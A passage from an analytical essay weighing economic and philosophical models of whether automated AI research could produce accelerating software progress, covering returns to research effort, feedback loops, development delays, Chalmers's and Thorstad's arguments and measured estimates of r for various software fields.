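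Automation can make a large difference even when *r* is below 1, provided that the stock of chips keeps growing. If the stock doubles every year and research effort grows only at that rate, efficiency doubles *r* times a year. If AI does all the research, effort grows both because there are more chips and because the software on them is more efficient. Efficiency growth then settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) doublings a year. This raises the rate from 0.5 doublings a year to one when *r* = 0.5, and from 0.8 to four when *r* = 0.8. The growth rate levels off and depends on a continuing supply of new chips, so this isn't self-sustaining acceleration, though the distinction might not matter much to people living through the change.

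A more serious doubt concerns the condition itself. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, making progress a hundred times as fast takes ten thousand times the effort, but enough effort can still produce any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues, for example, that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds, and some steps can't begin until others have finished. AI research has similar steps, since much of a training run consists of computations that depend on earlier ones.

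Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on how much effort a field can use at once. The ceiling rises as researchers develop better ways to divide and coordinate the work, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition still applies. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

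In Trammell's model, *r* > 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs. I find the argument hard to dismiss, though its practical importance depends on how high the ceiling is today. Automated researchers can share weights, code and experiment logs instantly, and Trammell expects the switch from people to machines to bring a large one-time jump. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

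### Adding up several feedback loops

In the model above, better software speeds up research only by increasing the number of automated researchers. But better software can also make each of them more capable, and the money they earn can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues represent all these effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. For a power such as $R^{\lambda}$, the elasticity is the exponent $\lambda$.

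Elasticities multiply along a loop. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises the rate of discovery by 1.2 per cent. The rise in efficiency then speeds up discovery by 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6 per cent. If efficiency also affects discovery in another way, the two effects add. The total is the feedback strength:

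$$\text{feedback strength} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

*C* is capability, and each subscript gives the output followed by the input. For example, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of capability to efficiency. The rate of discovery is $\dot{A}$ in Ord's equation. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the feedback strength exceeds 1, because the rate of discovery then rises by a larger percentage than efficiency does.

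The direct term, $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$, includes the growing difficulty of research. In the Jones law it equals $1 - \beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.7 it is 0.3, so the same effort produces 0.3 per cent more absolute progress in a field that is 1 per cent more advanced. The field would need 1 per cent more to maintain its growth rate. The loop through capability adds 0.6, which brings the total to 0.9, and growth still slows. If discovery responded to capability with an elasticity of 1.6 instead of 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. When research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, the total is $1 - \beta + \lambda$, which exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does.

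Researchers can't easily measure the response of discovery to capability, so Cunningham and colleagues split it by introducing research effort as an intermediate step. They subtract the direct term from both sides and divide by what remains on the right, which gives

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The two elasticities after *r* measure how much research effort rises with capability and how much capability rises with efficiency. Their product doesn't depend on the scale used for capability, because a change of scale that doubles one elasticity halves the other. This is useful because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. The 2026 estimate described earlier is based on this product.

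The simplest model leaves out experiments. Epoch AI warns that research needs them as well as researchers, and that better software may not make them much cheaper. Suppose automated researchers and experiments each account for half the cost of research. If a firm spends its budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's cost share, which here is 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers while experiments stay fixed then raises research effort by only about 41 per cent. If efficiency gains increase only the number of researchers, *r* must exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate.

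The loop also requires only the capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from broad ones that raise output across the economy. An AI system might become extremely good at speeding up training code, which is easy to test, and improve much less at running a hospital. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, while most people saw little change. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although discoveries could spill over into other areas.

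Simple addition no longer works when the stock of chips can also grow in response to progress. Suppose 1 per cent more efficient software makes software accumulate 0.7 per cent faster and chips 0.4 per cent faster, while 1 per cent more chips makes chips accumulate 0.7 per cent faster and software 0.4 per cent faster. Neither stock could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both rise by 1 per cent, each accumulates 1.1 per cent faster, and because 1.1 is greater than 1, their growth accelerates. For larger systems, economists arrange the elasticities in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which is 1.1 in this example.

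Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use this approach to combine feedback between fields of research with feedback through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. They ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, with fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, and it reached a singularity within six years. The simulation shows why *r* < 1 for software, a condition that applies only to software on a fixed stock of chips, wouldn't rule out an explosion, but it can't establish that the real economy would do the same.

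This analysis describes a single point in time. The elasticities can fall as a technology advances, so feedback strength that is above 1 today may not stay above 1.

### Development delays and the reproduction number

The equations so far let every gain in efficiency speed up research at once. In practice, developers have to test a discovery, build it into a new model, train the model and put it to work. Burtsev adds this delay and expresses the strength of the feedback as a reproduction number:

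$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is the potential boost to later research from a small gain in capability, $\chi$ (operational closure) is the share of that boost that gets through the development process, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. The name comes from epidemiology, where the reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1. Likewise, in Burtsev's model, a small gain in capability leads to larger gains later if $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ exceeds 1, and its effects fade if it doesn't.

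Suppose a small gain could raise the productivity of later research by 3 per cent, while making further progress 2 per cent harder. If half of the boost takes effect, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. If the laboratory speeds up its reviews so that 80 per cent takes effect, the number rises to 1.2, crossing the threshold of 1 with no change in the capability of its models. If the whole boost takes effect and capability is the logarithm of *A*, the reproduction number is $\lambda/\beta$, or *r*.

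The amount of research a laboratory does each year doesn't appear in the formula. A laboratory that doubles its staff and chips may make discoveries twice as fast, but this doesn't change how much each discovery helps later research or how much harder it makes that research. Rapid progress is therefore different from self-amplifying progress. For example, suppose two laboratories follow the Jones law with $\lambda$ = 0.8 and no delay. The fast one has $\beta$ = 1, so its *r* is 0.8, and its first doubling takes three months. The slow one has $\beta$ = 0.6, so its *r* is 1.33, but its first doubling takes three years.

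| Years | Doublings at the fast laboratory | Doublings at the slow laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 16.6 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 18.4 | 14.3 |
| 22 | 19.1 | 21.5 |

The fast laboratory stays ahead for two decades, although its progress slows from the beginning. Anyone who compared only the two laboratories' total progress would probably misjudge which was more likely to produce an explosion. Changes in their doubling times would be a better guide.

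Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal. Burtsev describes a hypothetical path without feedback that reaches human-level AI after 24 years and a much higher level after 96. Adding feedback, with the reproduction number below 1 throughout, shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. He chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts. The larger effect on the second figure makes sense because the feedback has had longer to accumulate.

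The delay doesn't change the threshold in Burtsev's model, but it does limit how fast amplification can go. If $\tau$ is the time before a gain returns as better research, then however much research the laboratory does, the effect of a small extra gain can grow no faster than at the rate

$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}}{\tau}$$

In other words, it can grow by a factor of at most $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ per development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 44 per cent a year. Cutting the cycle to three months raises the limit to 107 per cent. Buying more chips raises it only if they shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback. With a reproduction number of 1.05 and a six-month cycle, the limit is about 10 per cent a year, which would be hard to detect against normal variation in the pace of research.

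With a fixed delay, the Jones law also no longer reaches infinity in finite time. The researchers in each cycle are those that the previous cycle's software made possible, so their number and the progress they can make are both finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as in the opening example with *k* = 1.1, but it could reach infinity in finite time only if the development cycle kept getting shorter, with no minimum length.

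## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the objection from diminishing returns

Philosophers have discussed diminishing returns without using the economists' exponents. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) restates Good's argument as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence: AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues as follows:

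1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its existing ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build successors.

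Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do the same much faster. The second premise depends on whether people build AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible. Simulating a brain may not be either, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Developers now build AI by machine learning, which is extendible because they can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The second premise therefore looks safer than it did in 2010.

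The third premise is the intelligence explosion itself.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the third premise by induction. Suppose AI₀ creates AI₁, the first AI+, which is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ. If each new system can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series will eventually reach AI++. For each step, he assumes what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

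This growth is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. If δ is a ratio of 1.1 and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, reaching AI++ takes 49 generations. If δ is a fixed amount, such as a tenth of human intelligence, it takes 990. Intelligence grows exponentially over generations in the first case and linearly in the second, and the percentage gain doesn't have to rise in either. Chalmers's argument therefore doesn't require acceleration by the stricter test used earlier.

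An intelligence explosion also needs speed, because 49 generations of two years each would take 98 years. Chalmers therefore also assumes that the machines will run on ever faster hardware. In his example, each machine takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. In calendar time, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. However, the 49th generation would have to build its successor in about a fifth of a microsecond, and real development cycles can't shrink that far. The proportionality thesis determines only how many generations are needed, so the speed of takeoff depends almost entirely on how long each one takes.

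The induction fails if the increments shrink. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent increase that leads to a 5 per cent increase, then 2.5 per cent, which is the series that stalled at 1.21 times its starting level. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that steps like these approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that his definitions rule this out, since every step must be at least δ. That is logically correct, but the objection then applies to the premise that such steps are always possible.

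As in the slowing case of the Jones law, shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling. If the *n*th generation's gain is 10/*n* per cent (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations. With diminishing returns, the argument's conclusion can therefore be true in principle but make no difference to anyone alive.

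Chalmers offers one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality would hold over a long series of improvements. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and that Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all.

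Both replies succeed. The example compares two designers, but the thesis is about what happens when a designed system becomes the next designer. Chalmers concedes that he has no conclusive argument. He was mildly disappointed that none of his 26 commentators focused on the thesis, because he thinks his case may depend largely on it.

A teacher in one of his audiences parodied the argument by defining a superteacher as someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, probably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because brains have limits. The form of Good's argument is therefore not enough without evidence that designing AI differs from teaching in these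 respects.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity *G* that amplifies itself, so that a system with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more *G*, and a capacity *H* that people care about and that rises with *G*. For instance, *G* might be programming ability and *H* a kind of scientific reasoning. This version is better because researchers can measure programming ability and because it separates two ways the argument could fail. *G* might stop amplifying itself, or it might explode without raising *H*.

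### Yudkowsky on returns to cognitive reinvestment

Chalmers gave little evidence about the size of the increments. Yudkowsky made their size the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he discusses it in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment. These are the gains a mind gets from using its thinking to improve its thinking, through more computing power, faster computers or improved algorithms. He proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves, so that everyone could see which curves were already inconsistent with the historical record.

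Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Brains grew from roughly 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to perhaps 850 in early *Homo erectus* and 1,350 in modern humans. Each increase took around two million years, and there's no sign that natural selection, a slow and mindless process, was ten times stronger near the end. Brains also use a lot of energy, so selection would have stopped favouring larger ones if the benefits of extra thinking had soon become too small to justify it. He infers that better cognitive designs did not become drastically harder to find between apes and humans.

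In the Jones law's terms, this is evidence that β was low over that range. The evidence is useful but has three limitations. First, selection for intelligence may have strengthened as human ancestors began to compete with one another socially, in which case the effort wasn't constant. Second, the range ends at human level, and nobody knows whether further gains are equally easy. Third, there is a selection effect like the one Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised against Chalmers's evolutionary argument. If the lineage had stalled at *Homo erectus*, nobody would be here to study it, so people can only examine the record of a lineage that didn't stall.

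Yudkowsky also argues that earlier optimisers could not rewrite their own core. Evolution produced brains, but brains did not redesign natural selection. People then invented farming, science and computers, each of which made later inventions easier, but nobody could use these inventions to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. An AI that could change its own equivalents of these would have a feedback loop that no human society has had.

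Yudkowsky is right that this makes human history a poor upper bound on what AI could do, but the new loop could still be weak. The self-applied compiler has access to all of its own code and gains almost nothing from it. Most of the self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 rewrite their scaffolds but not the language model, so they too leave most of their core unchanged. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to add a term to the feedback strength, but the size of that term is still an empirical question.

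### Hanson and the value of many small improvements

Robin Hanson disputed this argument in late 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky that they later published as a book. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work might let a single project get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought that useful minds, like useful economies, consist mostly of many small pieces of knowledge and skill, which many people develop and which spread through trade and copying. In his view, a project that cut itself off to improve itself would lose access to nearly all of this knowledge and skill.

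One of his cases was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools and used them to build better ones. Engelbart expected the gains to compound. The laboratory produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it did not advance faster than the rest of the industry. Other firms adopted its ideas one by one, and most of the later progress happened elsewhere.

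When laboratories share most of their ideas, the leader can improve quickly without getting far ahead. Suppose that every laboratory improves by 9 per cent a month using published ideas, and the leader gains another percentage point from discoveries it keeps secret. After a year the leader is only about 12 per cent ahead, although both it and its rivals have become roughly three times as good. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes a similar point. It grants that a self-improving system would gain a compounding advantage, but concludes that self-improvement must also outpace the other ways of getting ahead if it is to produce a single dominant AI.

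Hanson's objection is therefore mostly about which system accelerates. He accepts that acceleration is possible. In his 2001 growth model, machine intelligence raises economic growth from about 4 per cent a year to about 40 per cent. If he is right about sharing, the system that improves itself is the whole AI industry, and feedback within it could still be strong. The success of language models doesn't clearly favour either side. They acquire an enormous amount of detailed content, as Hanson would expect, but through a fairly simple training method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

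Hanson also objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that ordinary progress would reach AI++ eventually, because average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade and culture develops too. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might be AI+ but is far less than the gap between a person and a mouse. Chalmers has the stronger argument, because his claim was about centuries and Hanson's sources of growth are too slow to reach AI++ in that time.

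### Objections about where growth must end

Yampolskiy's 2015 survey collects several objections that would hold even if self-improvement were extremely rapid for a while. Physics limits how fast matter can compute. Some problems have a best solution, so a program that plays perfect draughts can't get any better at it. No program can solve certain other problems. For many more, the computation needed probably grows so fast with the size of the problem that extra hardware helps only a little and extra intelligence doesn't help at all.

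Computing hardware is far from its physical limit. By a common estimate, Bremermann's limit, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. A modern AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, or perhaps 10¹⁷ operations on single bits. The gap is a factor of 10³³, or about 110 doublings. Nobody expects engineers to get near the limit, but even a tenth of those doublings would be a two-thousandfold improvement.

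Yampolskiy takes another limit from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, which applies to a program that improves itself with no outside input. Anyone who has the first version and the number *n* can reconstruct the *n*th version by running the program. The *n*th version can therefore contain only about log₂ *n* more bits of information than the first, which is 20 bits after a million rewrites. But a program may gain a lot of ability while gaining little information. A very short program can play perfect chess if it has enough time, and a long sequence of rewrites might find a fast program that does the same. The limit also doesn't apply to systems that learn from data and experiments, as all current ones do.

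Yampolskiy's convergence theory also concerns where self-improvement ends. He argues that self-improving systems that start from different designs would face the same physics and mathematics, and so would end up with the same optimal design. This may be true, though systems with different goals or hardware might have different optima. Either way, they could reach an optimum quickly or slowly, and Yampolskiy doesn't think such limits rule out rapid improvement. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) answers six arguments by Toby Walsh, who accepts that machines may surpass people but doubts that runaway growth would follow. Yampolskiy grants that a singularity may not happen but leans towards thinking that it will.

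Thorstad adds examples of growth that ran into physical limits or stopped. The best circuits he describes have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for long. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model that fitted its growth well predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

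The population example supports both sides. A curve can fit past growth well without showing when the growth will end. But Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the population growth rate had risen over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore lasted a very long time, and it ended because people began to have fewer children, not because population hit a physical ceiling. A sceptic about AI would have to show that something similar will interrupt progress early, and the existence of limits alone doesn't show that.

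### Does falling research productivity prevent acceleration?

Thorstad's better argument is that progress gets harder along the way. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs; in the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems being studied rather than from the researchers, so replacing people with machines won't remove it.

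That last point is sound, and it means machines couldn't escape diminishing returns just by being clever. But any positive β means that research productivity falls, and progress can still accelerate as long as λ is larger than β. Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows this. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about every two years, or some 21 times in all, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Keeping up that pace therefore took about eighteen times as much research. That is just over four doublings of research effort, so each one went with about five doublings of the transistor count.

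By the relation derived in the last section, *r* was then about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity. The number of researchers didn't grow that way because transistors can't design chips unaided. The fishing argument therefore shows that acceleration needs growing research effort. Whether AI can supply that effort fast enough depends on *r*, which differs greatly between drugs, crops and chips.

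Thorstad has a further argument that avoids this reply. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, it could grow exponentially only if computing power grew much faster than exponentially. He adds that transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

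The challenge is fair, but the survey's result depends partly on the units. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noticed that whenever his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it fails on a rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm. Acceleration depends on how much an improvement speeds up the research that follows it. As the last section showed, the choice of scale cancels out of that calculation, so linear gains on a benchmark don't settle whether research will accelerate.

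François Chollet, who later created the ARC reasoning benchmarks, made a similar argument about science as a whole in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He treats science as an existing self-improving system, since its discoveries give scientists better instruments, computers and methods. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he judges that the significance of their discoveries has grown only steadily, with physics, for example, progressing about as much in the second half of the twentieth century as in the first. He attributes this to the difficulty of sharing work among ever more people, and to fields getting harder as they mature.

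Chollet's argument bears directly on acceleration because it describes science as a feedback loop that has run for centuries without a takeoff. Its weakness is that his scale relies on judgements of significance. If people judge a discovery by how impressive it looks compared with what came before, steady significance could hide exponential growth in what science can do. Science also differs from AI because it produced better tools for scientists but did not produce more scientists as fast as a company can copy software.

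Chollet also denies that intelligence is a quantity a machine could keep raising on its own. He argues that a brain works only as part of a body, an environment and a culture, and that most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He also argues that no system can be good at every possible problem, since being better at some means being worse at others. This last claim is a theorem if every possible problem counts equally, but Chalmers's version of the argument with *G* and *H* requires progress only on the problems of AI research. The dependence on an environment is a more serious objection, because an AI that has to wait for results from the world can't learn faster than those results arrive.

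Thorstad also scrutinises the argument of Nick Bostrom, who models the rate of improvement as optimisation power (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for each further gain). In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to stay low partly because developers could simplify an emulated brain, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of these would help but objects that none is a reason to expect *sustained* growth. He is right, because a system can read the Library of Congress only once and then needs a different source of improvement.

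He concludes that extraordinary growth claims need extraordinary evidence, and that their defenders haven't supplied it. The more growth a claim involves, the more evidence it needs. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote in response to critics like Thorstad, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better support and is less exposed to the objections. An abstract for a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that a rapid change large enough to matter for safety is credible.

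This reply works against an objection that applies only over many orders of magnitude, since the earlier example reached a thousandfold gain in under twelve years even with *r* just below the threshold. That example also helps answer the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, which criticises explosive growth models for their knife-edge. The criticism is a good reason to doubt the models' prediction of infinite growth, but not their prediction of the first few doublings.

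### Do *n* copies of a researcher do *n* times the work?

The replies so far assume that more efficient software supplies proportionately more research labour. *Rebooting the singularity* expresses this assumption by setting a parameter, γ, to 1, and a reader who commented on the paper online challenged it. The reader pointed out that language models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy, and that a second copy of an AI is identical to the first, so it doesn't add the different ideas and training that a second human researcher would.

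One of the paper's authors answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory can duplicate. Copies of Ava would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, as people do. Hiring also has diminishing returns, because a laboratory that recruits *n* more engineers has to accept progressively weaker candidates. The copies would also work on different tasks, so a model's accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. The author concluded that γ is about 1.

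The reader agreed that a few Avas would produce proportionately more, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to be a "groupthink factory" whose members all shared the same blind spots. Asking five copies of a chatbot for research ideas doesn't make the final idea five times as good.

Both of them are right about some kinds of work. When many copies attempt the same problem and the laboratory keeps the best answer, the earlier best-of-*n* calculation applies, and each tenfold increase in copies adds less than the one before. But a thousand copies can do a thousand times the work of one if there are a thousand independent experiments to run. Real research includes both kinds of work. Developers can also vary the copies by training them on different data or giving them different assignments, though nobody has shown that this reproduces the disagreements between people that the reader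 thinks science depends on.

The dispute also leaves out the other loop described earlier, in which better software makes each researcher smarter. Ord therefore regards models that count only the number of researchers as something of a lower bound.

How much γ matters depends on the returns to research. If doubling efficiency multiplies the effective number of researchers by 2^γ, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if λγ is greater than β, which is the same as γ being greater than 1/*r*. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, γ has to exceed 0.75. At γ = 0.7, doubling efficiency would add only 62 per cent to the research force instead of 100, and growth would slow down. If *r* were 2, progress would accelerate even with γ at 0.51, but if *r* were 1.1, γ would have to be at least 0.91, and modest groupthink among the Avas would be enough to prevent an explosion.

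## Measured returns to AI research

Researchers can estimate *r* before laboratories are automated, because it describes how a field responds to research effort, which people have been supplying for years. The estimate requires records of how much more efficient a technology has become and how much research went into it.

Suppose that over ten years a field's software becomes 64 times as efficient, while its research staff grows from 1,000 to 16,000. Efficiency has doubled six times and research effort four times, so

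$$r = \frac{\log_2 64}{\log_2 16} = \frac{6}{4} = 1.5$$

Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.59 times as much research as the one before, since $2^{1/1.5}$ is 1.59. If AI did the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency would also double the workforce, so the next doubling would take 79 per cent as long.

Strictly, *r* compares efficiency with all the research done so far. In a field that has grown steadily for a long time, cumulative research and current staff grow at the same rate, so a count of staff can be used instead. The count can be wrong without affecting *r*, as long as it is wrong by the same factor throughout. For example, if half the staff worked on efficiency throughout, effort still doubled four times. But if that share rose from a tenth to four tenths, effort grew from 100 people to 6,400, which is six doublings and makes *r* 1.

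*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, makes this kind of comparison across many fields and is the source of the figure for the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research. Epoch AI reports that the paper found an *r* of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, which means that doubling the economy's productivity takes nearly nine times as much research. Epoch AI's own attempt to reproduce the result gave 0.25, which means sixteen times as much.

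Computing hardware is at the other extreme, with an *r* of about 7 historically and about 5 for the chips used in AI, according to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though they think both figures may be too high. Ideas got harder to find in both hardware and the whole economy, yet the estimates of *r* differ about twentyfold. Neither estimate is a good guide to *r* for AI software, so researchers have to measure that separately.

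### Estimates for different kinds of software

The best records come from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI converts those points into computing time. For example, if doubling the engine's computing time added 70 points, a change worth 7 points would be a tenth of a doubling, equivalent to running the old program on a computer 7 per cent faster. Epoch AI measures research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes. It estimates *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

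For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years. It measured effort by the number of people publishing relevant work, and used the rate of progress to narrow a wide initial range of possible values for *r*. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is little evidence. With one data point, there's no way to check whether the Jones law fits.

Two later studies also cover language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies the same method, using published papers as the measure of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in staff at leading AI laboratories.

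| Software | Source | Measure of effort | Central *r* | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Epoch AI | Tests of changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | Epoch AI | Authors | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Epoch AI | Authors | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
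| Solvers for logical formulas | Epoch AI | Authors | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Language models | Tadepalli | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Seven of the eight central estimates are above 1, but only one of the intervals excludes 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to the estimate for chess, where the data are best, while Forethought prefers the one for computer vision, which is closer to modern AI. Those two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1.

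The threshold applies to software that comes to need less compute to run, so it is less meaningful for some rows than for others. The vision data measure the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure the number of examples a system needs. An *r* of 1.4 for training therefore doesn't by itself imply acceleration.

Within one field, the choice of data can move the estimate of *r* across the threshold. Forethought cites two measurements of how fast training efficiency improved in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. OpenAI, which compared systems at a fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months from 2012 to 2019. If research effort grew equally fast in both periods, replacing the first figure with the second would cut *r* from 1.4 to about 0.8.

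### Adjusting the estimate for capability and fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson first raise the vision figure because it covers only training. Developers also improve a model after its main training, for instance with a better scaffold, and those gains multiply with the earlier ones. If training becomes twice as efficient and a new scaffold doubles what the model can do with the same compute, overall efficiency quadruples. They think including these gains could raise *r* by up to a factor of two.

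They allow up to another factor of two for new capabilities. Recent models are useful largely because they do things older models couldn't do at any price, which a measure of cost doesn't capture. These two changes, along with the evidence from other kinds of software, bring their best guess to between 1 and 4.

They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. More chips allowed more experiments, and each new scale of computing may also have offered some easy discoveries that nobody could look for before. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have neither advantage.

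These adjustments have sensible reasons, but their sizes are guesses. They could multiply the estimate by four and then halve it, while the starting vision figure is only 1.4 times the threshold. The final range therefore depends at least as much on Eth and Davidson's judgement as on the measurements. The allowance for later improvements is also too generous if the number of people working on them grew faster than the number of researchers in the original count, because the estimate would then omit some of the effort as well as some of the gains.

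Tadepalli objects to combining capability and efficiency into a single return. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and estimates a separate return for each. The return on efficiency concerns how much work a chip can do on tasks AI can already perform, while the return on capability concerns how quickly the tasks only people can do stop holding research back. Both returns must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips.

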